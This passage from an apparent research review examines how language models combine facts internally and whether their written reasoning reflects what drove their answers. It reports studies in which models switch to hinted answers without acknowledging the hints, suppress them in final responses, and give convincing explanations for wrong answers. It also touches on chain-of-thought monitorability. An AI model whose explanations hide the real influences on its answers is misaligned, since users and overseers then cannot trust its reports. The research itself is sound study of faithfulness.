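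Even then, the model may have another route to the answer. Suppose "Austin" gets 3 points of support through Texas and 2 from a direct association between Dallas and Austin, and every other city gets at most 1. If we delete the Texas information, "Austin" still wins with 2 points. If we replace Texas with California, "Sacramento" gets 3 points and beats Austin's 2. The swap succeeds, although the model could have answered correctly without the bridge entity. To rule out another route, an experimenter would have to remove the bridge information everywhere and find that the model no longer answers correctly.

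### Early evidence for two hops in order

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for each hop separately in LLaMA-2 models in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). In one prompt, the model has to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", so the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. For the first hop, they tested whether mentioning this song instead of another singer's song made Stevie Wonder easier to detect in the hidden states. For the second hop, they tested whether strengthening that signal brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder directly.

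The evidence was strong for the first hop and only moderate for the second. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. According to the summary in Pan, Liang and colleagues' survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), the model reliably recalls the bridge entity but often fails to apply it.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Hopping Too Late*. Using Patchscopes on questions such as "Who was the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", they found that early layers identify the bridge entity, John Lennon, and later layers use it to find the answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, so if it identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may be unable to recall his wife.

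Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the layers in between again. This gives the model a second chance to use the bridge entity, and they report that it corrected some wrong answers. But they counted a question as corrected if any of the copies they tried produced the right answer, so the method shows what the model could do with the right adjustment but doesn't provide a way to choose that adjustment in advance.

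Other experiments support processing in stages, though not always in the same order. Pan and colleagues describe a small network that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths through tree diagrams. The network works backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree per layer. A network can therefore combine facts step by step without starting from the first entity in the question.

### Ruling out a remembered pair

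A model may have seen Dallas and Austin together so often in training that it can link them without going through Texas. To limit such shortcuts, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set called SOCRATES, which leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The paper studies questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could get this right because it has seen her name near "United States", or because the United States is a common answer.

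When the best models could answer questions about each fact separately, they also answered the combined question about 80% of the time if the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year. So a model that can answer when Johansson was born and where the 1984 Olympics took place will usually fail to combine the two facts without writing out the year.

Pan and colleagues report that removing direct shortcuts cut performance to nearly a third. They also note that Patchscopes found the bridge entity in questions the models seemed to reason through, but not in those prone to shortcuts. This makes decoding more useful than it would be if the bridge entity appeared in both groups. But the finding is a correlation, and the questions with a decodable bridge entity may concern better-known facts.

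*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts to rule out remembered pairs. The researchers trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on these facts, then asked questions that required two of them. The models failed, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and they already knew the other. For example, a model might learn that an invented person was born in Dallas and then correctly name the state where that person was born. The model can't have memorized that answer, because no earlier text mentions the person.

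The success shows that models can combine two facts without writing anything down. The failure is harder to generalize from, because a model may store facts from a short round of extra training differently from facts that appeared many times in its original training.

### What happened when Texas became California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave the best-known demonstration that an intermediate step affects the answer. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using features, units that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced the answer "Austin".

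One group of features represented Texas, and another promoted the name of a capital. Both fed into features that promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento" instead. This goes further than decoding because it shows that the state features affect the answer.

They also found a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the Texas features. Texas was decodable and affected the answer, but it was not the only route, so the model reasoned only partly through Texas.

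The trace covers one short sentence, and the second network imitates the model imperfectly. The replacement is stronger evidence than the trace because it changed the model's own output. The replacement doesn't show how often the model uses a bridge entity for less familiar questions or for questions with more hops.

### Can the answer appear before the bridge entity?

Liu and colleagues tested longer chains in two fairly small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops and labelled intermediate facts. For the main test, they kept only questions for which a model answered both the whole question and every separate hop correctly.

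They applied Patchscopes to each question at the end of the subject, which is the entity the question starts from (such as Dallas), and at the last token, where the model is about to answer. If a model completes the hops in layer order, the first bridge entity should become decodable at the subject at an earlier layer than the final answer does at the last token. The table gives the average earliest layer at which each could be decoded, before any filtering.

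| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

Liu and colleagues found that on four-hop questions, the answer became decodable in Llama 3 8B more than one layer before the first bridge entity. They call this layer-order inversion and argue that it contradicts a strict sequence of hops. They found no inversion on two-hop questions, so their results don't conflict with the order Biran and colleagues reported for those questions.

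The evidence for longer questions is mixed. In these averages, GPT-J-6B's final answer never comes before the first bridge entity, and the gap is wider at four hops than at three. However, the model had only 42 usable four-hop questions, so its four-hop average is unreliable. Liu and colleagues also counted individual questions and found that inversion becomes more common with more hops, so the Llama result doesn't depend on a few extreme cases.

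Patchscopes can also produce noisy text from early layers, and some of that text may mention the right answer by chance. Llama 3 8B's four-hop inversion remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out suspicious outputs. But the bridge entity could still be present at an earlier layer in a form that Patchscopes can't turn into text, so the order in which two things become decodable is only indirect evidence of the order in which the model computed them.

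Their alternative account has two stages. First, the early layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, mostly in their MLP blocks, which process each position separately. The text so far can trigger recall of a later fact before the model has resolved the earlier ones. Then attention in the later layers selects the information that fits the question. On this view, resolving the hops in order is just the most likely pattern, and a shortcut happens when the model goes straight to an answer it recalled early.

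For the Dallas question, the words "capital" and "state" could make Austin, Sacramento and other state capitals likely answers before the model has identified Texas. Identifying Texas would then help it choose among answers it had already recalled. In that case, replacing Texas with California would still change the answer to "Sacramento", so Anthropic's experiment is compatible with both accounts.

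To test whether early recall matters, Liu and colleagues used activation patching, taking the replacement values from a run with noise added to the subject's vector. For the value at position i and layer l, they measured

effect(i, l) = P_normal − P_replaced,

where both terms are probabilities of the correct answer.

In GPT-J-6B, replacing early values at the end of the question did more damage than replacing them at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the subject mattered much more. Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, therefore seems to rely less on an early guess at the end of the question, even though it shows the clearer inversion. Being able to decode an answer early doesn't mean that the early version has much effect.

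The noise also disrupts everything that depends on the subject, not just the answer or the bridge entity. A more specific test would replace the early representation of one final answer with that of another while leaving the bridge entities unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of the early signal as a kind of intuition is still a hypothesis.

Their counts also show how often knowing each fact was enough. I⁠f a model could answer every hop separately, it answered the combined question correctly this often:

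| Hops | GPT-J-6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 233 of 531 (44%) | 609 of 1,029 (59%) |
| 3 | 133 of 499 (27%) | 330 of 807 (41%) |
| 4 | 42 of 220 (19%) | 275 of 672 (41%) |

When the models failed, the later facts were less often decodable in the early layers, and the right answer often did not stand out in the later layers. Biran and colleagues' account predicts some of the same failures, since a model that finds the bridge entity late will have trouble recalling the facts that follow from it.

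### How many hops can current models manage without writing?

These experiments on hidden states mostly used small or old models. Newer models can combine more facts before writing anything, though their scores depend heavily on whether they have to remember the facts.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) uses questions that link unrelated facts through numbers. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall that the atomic number is 43, add it to 1900 and recall the winner for 1943, George de Hevesy. Few texts are likely to mention technetium and that prize together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. A correct answer is therefore fairly good evidence that the model worked out the intermediate number in some form.

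The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, the prompt had filler after the question (the numbers from 1 to 300). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro's scores are less certain because users can't turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply for the model and marked the answer wrong if the model returned any reasoning. There is a small chance that the model sometimes produced reasoning that the service didn't return, which would make its scores too high. The unusual format could also have made them too low.

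The filler gives the model more positions to work on at the same time, but no information about the question and no extra layers. The gain therefore suggests that some of the difficulty lies in recalling or comparing facts in parallel, not only in running out of layers. That fits the idea of broad early recall, but nobody looked inside these models to check.

Supplying the facts made the task far easier. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, listing every possible value, such as all the prize winners by year. With the problem and tables repeated, it answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. From memory, it had done worse than Opus 4. The model therefore struggled mainly with recalling the next fact based on one it had just worked out, rather than with following a chain of matching entries.

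*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 1,000 lookup questions with up to ten hops. The model answered all of them correctly without any reasoning tokens, while GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly. Differences in the instructions and number of attempts are unlikely to explain the 37-point gap. If the prompts supplied the facts, as the word "lookup" suggests, the result shows that GPT-6 Astra can follow long chains internally, but not that it can recall ten linked facts from memory.

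The ability seems to improve as models get better at predicting text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity in a base model, the version that exists before later training, goes with better reasoning without written steps. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i),

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also collects evidence of a strong correlation.

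OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture help as well. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through some layers more than once. This would resemble automatic back-patching. If the model identified a bridge entity late in the first pass, layers that store facts about that entity could use it in the next pass.

A model with lower perplexity can probably recall more facts, so it could answer more two-hop questions from memory even if it were no better at combining them. SOCRATES avoids this problem by counting only questions for which the model can recall both facts. Applying the same check to newer models would show how much of their improvement comes from combining facts better and how much from recalling more of them.

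## Does written reasoning report the steps the model used?

A language model can write an explanation before or after giving its answer. Reasoning written first becomes part of the model's input, so it can help produce the answer. An explanation or citation added afterwards can't have influenced the answer.

An explanation written after the answer can still be faithful. For the island question, the model may have identified Honolulu in its hidden states, used it to find Laysan, and then reported this correctly. But it may also have taken a shortcut and only later worked out which city belongs in the explanation. The reader sees the same text either way. Reasoning written before the answer can affect the answer but still leave out what influenced it most.

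### Explanations written after the answer

Researchers can sometimes decode a bridge entity from a model's hidden states and compare it with the entity in the explanation. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *NeuroFaith* for two-hop questions that models had to answer from memory. In one example, the model must name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The bridge entity is Ingmar Bergman and the answer is Sweden.

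Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and then explains its answer.
2. A second language model reads the explanation and extracts the bridge entity, such as Ingmar Bergman.
3. Patchscopes turns hidden states from the original answer into words. Bhan and colleagues look around the end of the starting entity, here *Persona*, because earlier work had found bridge entities there.
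4. If the name from the explanation appears in at least one of the decoded texts, the explanation counts as faithful.

An explanation passes the test if the entity it names matches the one in the model's hidden states, even if that entity is wrong. In one case, a model answered correctly, but its explanation failed because it named Morris Halle while the hidden states contained Noam Chomsky, the entity that the question required. An explanation that named the wrong director of *Persona* would pass if the hidden states contained the same wrong director.

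The table gives percentages for four models. The last three columns cover only the questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Explanation names the right bridge entity | Right bridge entity decoded | Explanation matches a hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1 | 58.0 | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6 | 74.0 | 58.5 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3 | 77.8 | 64.9 | 68.8 |
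| Mistral-7B | 21.2 | 70.2 | 52.9 | 51.1 |

When Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-7B answered correctly, their explanations matched a hidden state 68.8% and 51.1% of the time, but they answered only about 22% and 21% of the questions correctly. When they answered incorrectly, the match rates were 60.2% and 32.6%.

A mismatch between an explanation and the Patchscopes decoding doesn't prove that the explanation is false. Gemma-2-27B named the right bridge entity in 77.8% of its explanations of correct answers, but Patchscopes found that entity only 64.9% of the time. So in at least 12.9% of cases, the explanation named the right entity but Patchscopes didn't find it. These cases make up at least two-fifths of the explanations that failed the test. The model may have taken a shortcut and worked out the bridge entity afterwards, which would make the explanation plausible but unfaithful. Or it may have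 used the entity in a form or place that Patchscopes missed.

Bhan and colleagues instead interpret the gap between these two columns as a sign that models sometimes find the right entity internally but fail to mention it. That may be true of individual questions, but the averages suggest the opposite, because every model named the right entity more often than Patchscopes detected it.

A match isn't conclusive either, because the model may not use everything in its hidden states. They might encode Bergman whenever the word *Persona* appears, even if the question only asks when the film came out. Bhan and colleagues used a stronger test on a separate task, sorting news articles and legal texts by topic. They removed a concept from the hidden states and measured whether the model became less confident in its answer. On the two-hop questions, they tested only whether the entity was present,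 not whether replacing it would change the answer.

They also tried to improve the explanations by adjusting the model's hidden states as the model wrote them. Across the three Gemma models, this turned between 8.7% and 11.1% of failing explanations into passing ones.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether the reasoning a model writes before answering leaves out something that influenced the answer. They add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose the island question has four answer options and a model correctly chooses Laysan. An experimenter asks again but adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is Oahu. The model now writes that Honolulu is on Oahu and chooses Oahu. The hint probably caused the new answer, because nothing else in the question changed. If the reasoning doesn't mention the professor, it leaves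 out the probable reason the model changed its answer.

Researchers repeat this over many questions and calculate

acknowledgment rate = switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer.

Young (*Lie to Me*, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They found that suggested answers and other biasing features could change a language model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. That study came before models trained specifically to write long reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

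Young then tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmarks MMLU and GPQA. Neither benchmark is designed to test multi-hop reading. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints attributed that answer to a professor, to the model itself in an earlier conversation, or to unauthorized access to the answer key. Others put the answer in a data tag or described what an automatic grader expected.

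The text hints changed 10,276 answers. Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. In the main method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and three language models voted on the cases where none were found.

| Model | Hint acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Hint acknowledged, phrase search and vote | Difference in points |
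|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | +6.5 |
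| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

Model size explained little of the variation. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are the same size, but their rates under the main method differ by almost 25 points.

The ranking of models depends on the method, although Young describes it as stable. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first under the second method, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from third to ninth. The two methods differ most on the professor hint, with acknowledgment rates of 53.9% and 97.3%. The models apparently mentioned the professor almost every time, but Claude often judged that the reasoning didn't depend on the professor's opinion. For instance, a model could write that it will check the professor's claim and then give a seemingly independent argument for the same answer.

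The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made models more likely to discuss them. The judging criteria also differed, and the company hosting the model may have updated it. So neither figure shows how often DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is faithful in general.

Many users see only the final response, not the reasoning before it. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models detect the hint but suppress it in the final response, though a final response to a multiple-choice question may be too short to discuss where the answer came from.

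Asking a model afterwards whether it noticed a hint doesn't show whether the hint influenced its answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) put misleading hints into exam questions for 11 models. The models mentioned the hints in 20.7% of all trials, including those in which the hint had no effect. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it when asked, even if it hadn't influenced the first answer.

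Telling the models to report any hints raised the rate to 100%, but they also seemed to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. The 68.2% figure may be too high because Mehta searched the responses for words such as "hint", "metadata" and "notice", so a model that wrote "I notice no hints" could count as having reported one.

### Is reasoning unfaithful if it omits the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have concluded too much from these omissions. A network combines many pieces of information at once, and a few sentences can't describe them all. Reasoning that leaves out the professor may be incomplete, but everything it includes could still have contributed to the answer.

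They tested this on three datasets that they describe as multi-hop: OpenBookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy. StrategyQA comes closest to the questions discussed so far. To answer its question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", a model has to compare when Aristotle lived with when laptops were invented. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, many of which are only loosely multi-hop. None of the tests involved finding a bridge entity in supplied documents.

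Three small language models did badly on the usual hint test, leaving the hint out of their reasoning at least 80% of the time when it changed their answer. Zaman and Srivastava then looked for other evidence that reasoning that omitted the hint still mattered to the answer.

One test replaced the model's whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text must have affected it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with one kind of hint. In the other 40%, Llama-3.2-3B gave the same answer without its reasoning.

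Another test targeted individual steps. The researchers retrained the model to unlearn one statement from its reasoning, then asked the question again without letting it write out any reasoning. For the Aristotle question, they might make it unlearn when people invented laptops. If the answer changed, the model had probably been relying on that knowledge. On each of the three datasets, at least half of the chains that Llama-3.2-3B wrote contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. One such step was enough for a chain to count, so long chains had more chances. The test also covered only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning.

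They also asked for many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. If c of n responses mention it, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% with 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete instead of unfaithful. But the chance of at least one mention always rises with more attempts unless the model never or always mentions the hint. A model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its responses would reach 89% after 16 attempts, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. Someone who reads a single response would still usually find no mention.

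The rate barely rose for two less conspicuous hints, a data tag and black squares marking an option. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this rules out chance mentions as the main explanation. But very low starting rates could produce the same result. If each response had a 0.5% chance of mentioning the hint, the rate after 16 responses would be only about 8%.

Their strongest evidence comes from exchanging the reasoning between the two versions of a question. Let h be the hinted answer. They calculated

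direct effect = P(h | hinted question, original reasoning) − P(h | original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(h | original question, reasoning written with the hint) − P(h | original question, original reasoning).

Suppose a model gives "Oahu" a probability of 0.1 without the professor's hint or the reasoning that the hint produced. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.2. Leaving out the hint but supplying the reasoning it produced raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, an indirect effect of 0.5. Most of the hint's effect therefore comes through the reasoning, even though the reasoning doesn't mention the professor.

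With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the written reasoning influenced the answer. The pattern was less consistent in larger models. When the hint was a data tag, Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

These results don't show that the written reasoning fully explains the answer. In the Oahu example, the argument about Honolulu would have helped produce the answer, but a reader would not learn from it that removing one sentence about a professor changes the answer back to Laysan. An explanation can be accurate about each step it includes and still mislead people about why the model reached its conclusion if it leaves out the deciding influence.

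The study also used a language model to detect whether reasoning mentioned a hint, and the model did this poorly. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning also applies to hops. If a model uses the fact that Honolulu is the capital of Hawaii but doesn't write it down, its written reasoning is incomplete. A hint test is designed to find such omissions. It can't detect unfaithful reasoning in which the model writes down the fact without having used it.

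### Changing a written step

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a step it has written by changing the step and letting the model continue. For example, if the model writes that the capital of Hawaii is Honolulu, the experimenter could change "Honolulu" to "Hilo" and see whether the next step refers to an island northwest of Hilo.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, ran tests of this kind on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps but are not multi-hop questions about documents. They gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution and asked them to finish it. They tested five changes, using 100 problems for each: an arithmetic error, a switch of units, a false claim about what the problem's author thinks, missing steps, and irrelevant extra sentences.

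In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons and a friend gives him 42 more. The altered solution put the total at 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the altered solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake, calculated 33 and reached the right answer.

The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or took from accuracy. The average covers all 13 models.

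| Model | Arithmetic error | Different units | False claim by author | Missing steps | Extra sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | −18.0 | −8.6 | −2.8 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

With 100 problems per test, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The losses from switching units are also hard to interpret. Many of the problems don't specify a unit for the answer, so a model that answered in seconds instead of hours may have made no mistake in its reasoning.

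When a small model repeats an arithmetic error from an altered step, its later steps clearly depend on that step, as we would expect if the model uses its written reasoning. When a stronger model still gets the right answer, the result is harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash had to use the false step to correct it, but another model might ignore the step and recalculate everything from the question. Both would have the same accuracy, even though the written step affected only one of them.

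When a model corrects an error in a solution, its text also becomes a less reliable record of the steps it used. Mistral Large received the same altered solution as Gemini 3 Flash and wrote that it would review it for mistakes. It then used the correct figure without identifying the error, so readers could not tell from its continuation which step it had rejected.

The partial solutions came from the dataset, not from the models under test. A model may rely on supplied reasoning either more or less than on its own, so the results may differ when it continues from its own reasoning.

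### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

People who read a chain of thought usually judge for themselves which steps were important. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had language models make such judgements and compared them with measurements of the steps' importance. Almost all of their material was mathematics, and it included no multi-hop questions.

They defined the importance of a step as its effect on the chance that the model reaches the final answer it originally gave. To estimate this, they stopped a solution just before the step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached that answer. They did the same from just after the step. The importance is

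A = Q − V,

where V is the share before the step and Q the share after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look much alike on the page.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points and the estimate was precise enough to be confident of this. Fewer than 3% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B with its longer "thinking" mode off met that standard. Language models that only read the solutions were poor at finding these steps. Judges trained for the task did better, but mostly on solutions with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps these judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in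 solutions with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in correct solutions. Random error in the measurements limited the best achievable figures to roughly 62% for wrong solutions and 72% for correct ones.

The difference may arise because the model often produced its wrong answer suddenly in the last step, which is easy to identify. Finding the sentence that led to a correct solution is harder, and that is what a reader usually wants from an explanation.

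A low importance score doesn't mean that the model skipped a step, because even a necessary step can score zero. Suppose a model always begins the island question by writing that the capital of Hawaii is Honolulu, and it ends with "Laysan" 90% of the time. If the reasoning is stopped just before that sentence and the model continues from there, it still ends with "Laysan" 90% of the time, because it writes the sentence again in every continuation. Stopping just after the sentence gives the same rate. The sentence's measured importance is therefore zero, even if the second hop depends entirely on the first. Du and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example from logic.

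The same caution applies to Du and colleagues' finding about strong models. Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step in 61% of its responses in thinking mode, compared with 24% without that mode. They conclude that the model has effectively solved these problems before it starts writing. But each continuation included the rest of the reasoning, so the result shows that the model reliably solves these problems but doesn't show that it could do so without writing the reasoning out.

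They also used the measure to test the effect of hints, giving Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asking whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, the figure fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. In most responses to prompts with a hint, no single step had much effect on the verdict, even if it mentioned the hint.

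People also find it hard to tell which earlier step influenced a later one. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school mathematics problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had influenced the next one. The participants were right 29% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. The most popular answer to each question was right only about 40% of the time.

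The participants may have understood the mathematics better than these scores suggest. In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When it was deleted, the model began a sentence about what to find first instead of writing that each sprint is 60 metres. The deletion changed what the model wrote next, but perhaps not how it calculated the distance. Someone looking for the facts behind the calculation would have no reason to choose the deleted sentence. The study is better evidence that readers can't predict how the text will continue than that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

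### Do convincing explanations mislead people?

An unfaithful explanation does the most harm when it persuades someone to accept a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured this by asking 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Before answering, participants saw a fictional AI system's answer, sometimes with an explanation. Half of the system's answers were wrong. ChatGPT had written the explanations, including persuasive ones for the wrong answers.

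When the system was right and gave no sources, adding an explanation raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2%. When it was wrong, adding an explanation lowered their accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2%. This drop amounts to about 14 people and could be chance on its own, but it fits the overall pattern that explanations made people more likely to agree with the system whether it was right or wrong.

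People rated the justifications for wrong and right answers almost the same, with averages of 5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale. An explanation also made them more confident when the system was wrong, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%. Links to sources helped somewhat, raising people's accuracy on the wrong answers from 21.8% to 31.8% when no explanation was shown.

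Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong without help, so the system isn't the only cause of the low accuracy. Few of the questions required more than one hop. ChatGPT wrote the explanations to defend an answer it had been given, so the study didn't test whether they were faithful. It does show that people can find explanations for right and wrong answers equally convincing.

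Contradictions helped people spot some of the wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained internal contradictions, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. For example, the explanation for the Brazil question included the claim that the country has more than two-thirds of the continent's people, but the population figures it gave were 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half.

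An explanation for a wrong answer to a multi-hop question may be consistent from beginning to end if it follows a competing chain, such as the one that led GPT-4 from Road Blaster to Jonathan Fields. To find the error, a reader would have to check the explanation against each condition in the question.

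## Does training against these failures make models sturdier and their explanations truer?

Readers may miss an error in a consistent explanation, so researchers have also tried to prevent these failures through training. They aim to keep answers correct when the text changes and to make explanations match what produced the answer. A model can meet either aim without the other. Suppose a model copies "Laysan" from the sentence containing "808 nmi northwest" and lists only that sentence as evidence. Its explanation is faithful, but a similar false sentence could still mislead it. Another model might withstand the reasoning-chain attack by learning to ignore any sentence that appears in all ten paragraphs, but it could still list the Honolulu sentence as evidence without having used it.

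### Retraining on attacked questions

The simplest approach is to put attacked questions into the training data. Jiang and Bansal made AddDoc versions of HotpotQA's training questions, added 40% of them to the ordinary training set and retrained their readers. These are the EM scores:

| Reader | Ordinary questions, before | Attacked questions, before | Ordinary questions, after | Attacked questions, after |
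|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| One-hop, also trained on supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop, also trained on supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The one-hop reader gained 11 points on attacked questions and lost less than one point on ordinary ones. When also trained on supporting facts, both readers did almost as well on attacked questions as on ordinary ones.

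The readers may have learned either to work out who employed Sachin Warrier or to recognize AddDoc's paragraphs. Jiang and Bansal checked one possible clue, the random titles that AddDoc balances with genuine paragraphs. Readers trained without this balancing did equally well on questions that included it, so they apparently did not rely on the titles. Moving the false paragraphs to the front made almost no difference, and doubling their number lowered the retrained readers' scores by only 1 to 4 points.

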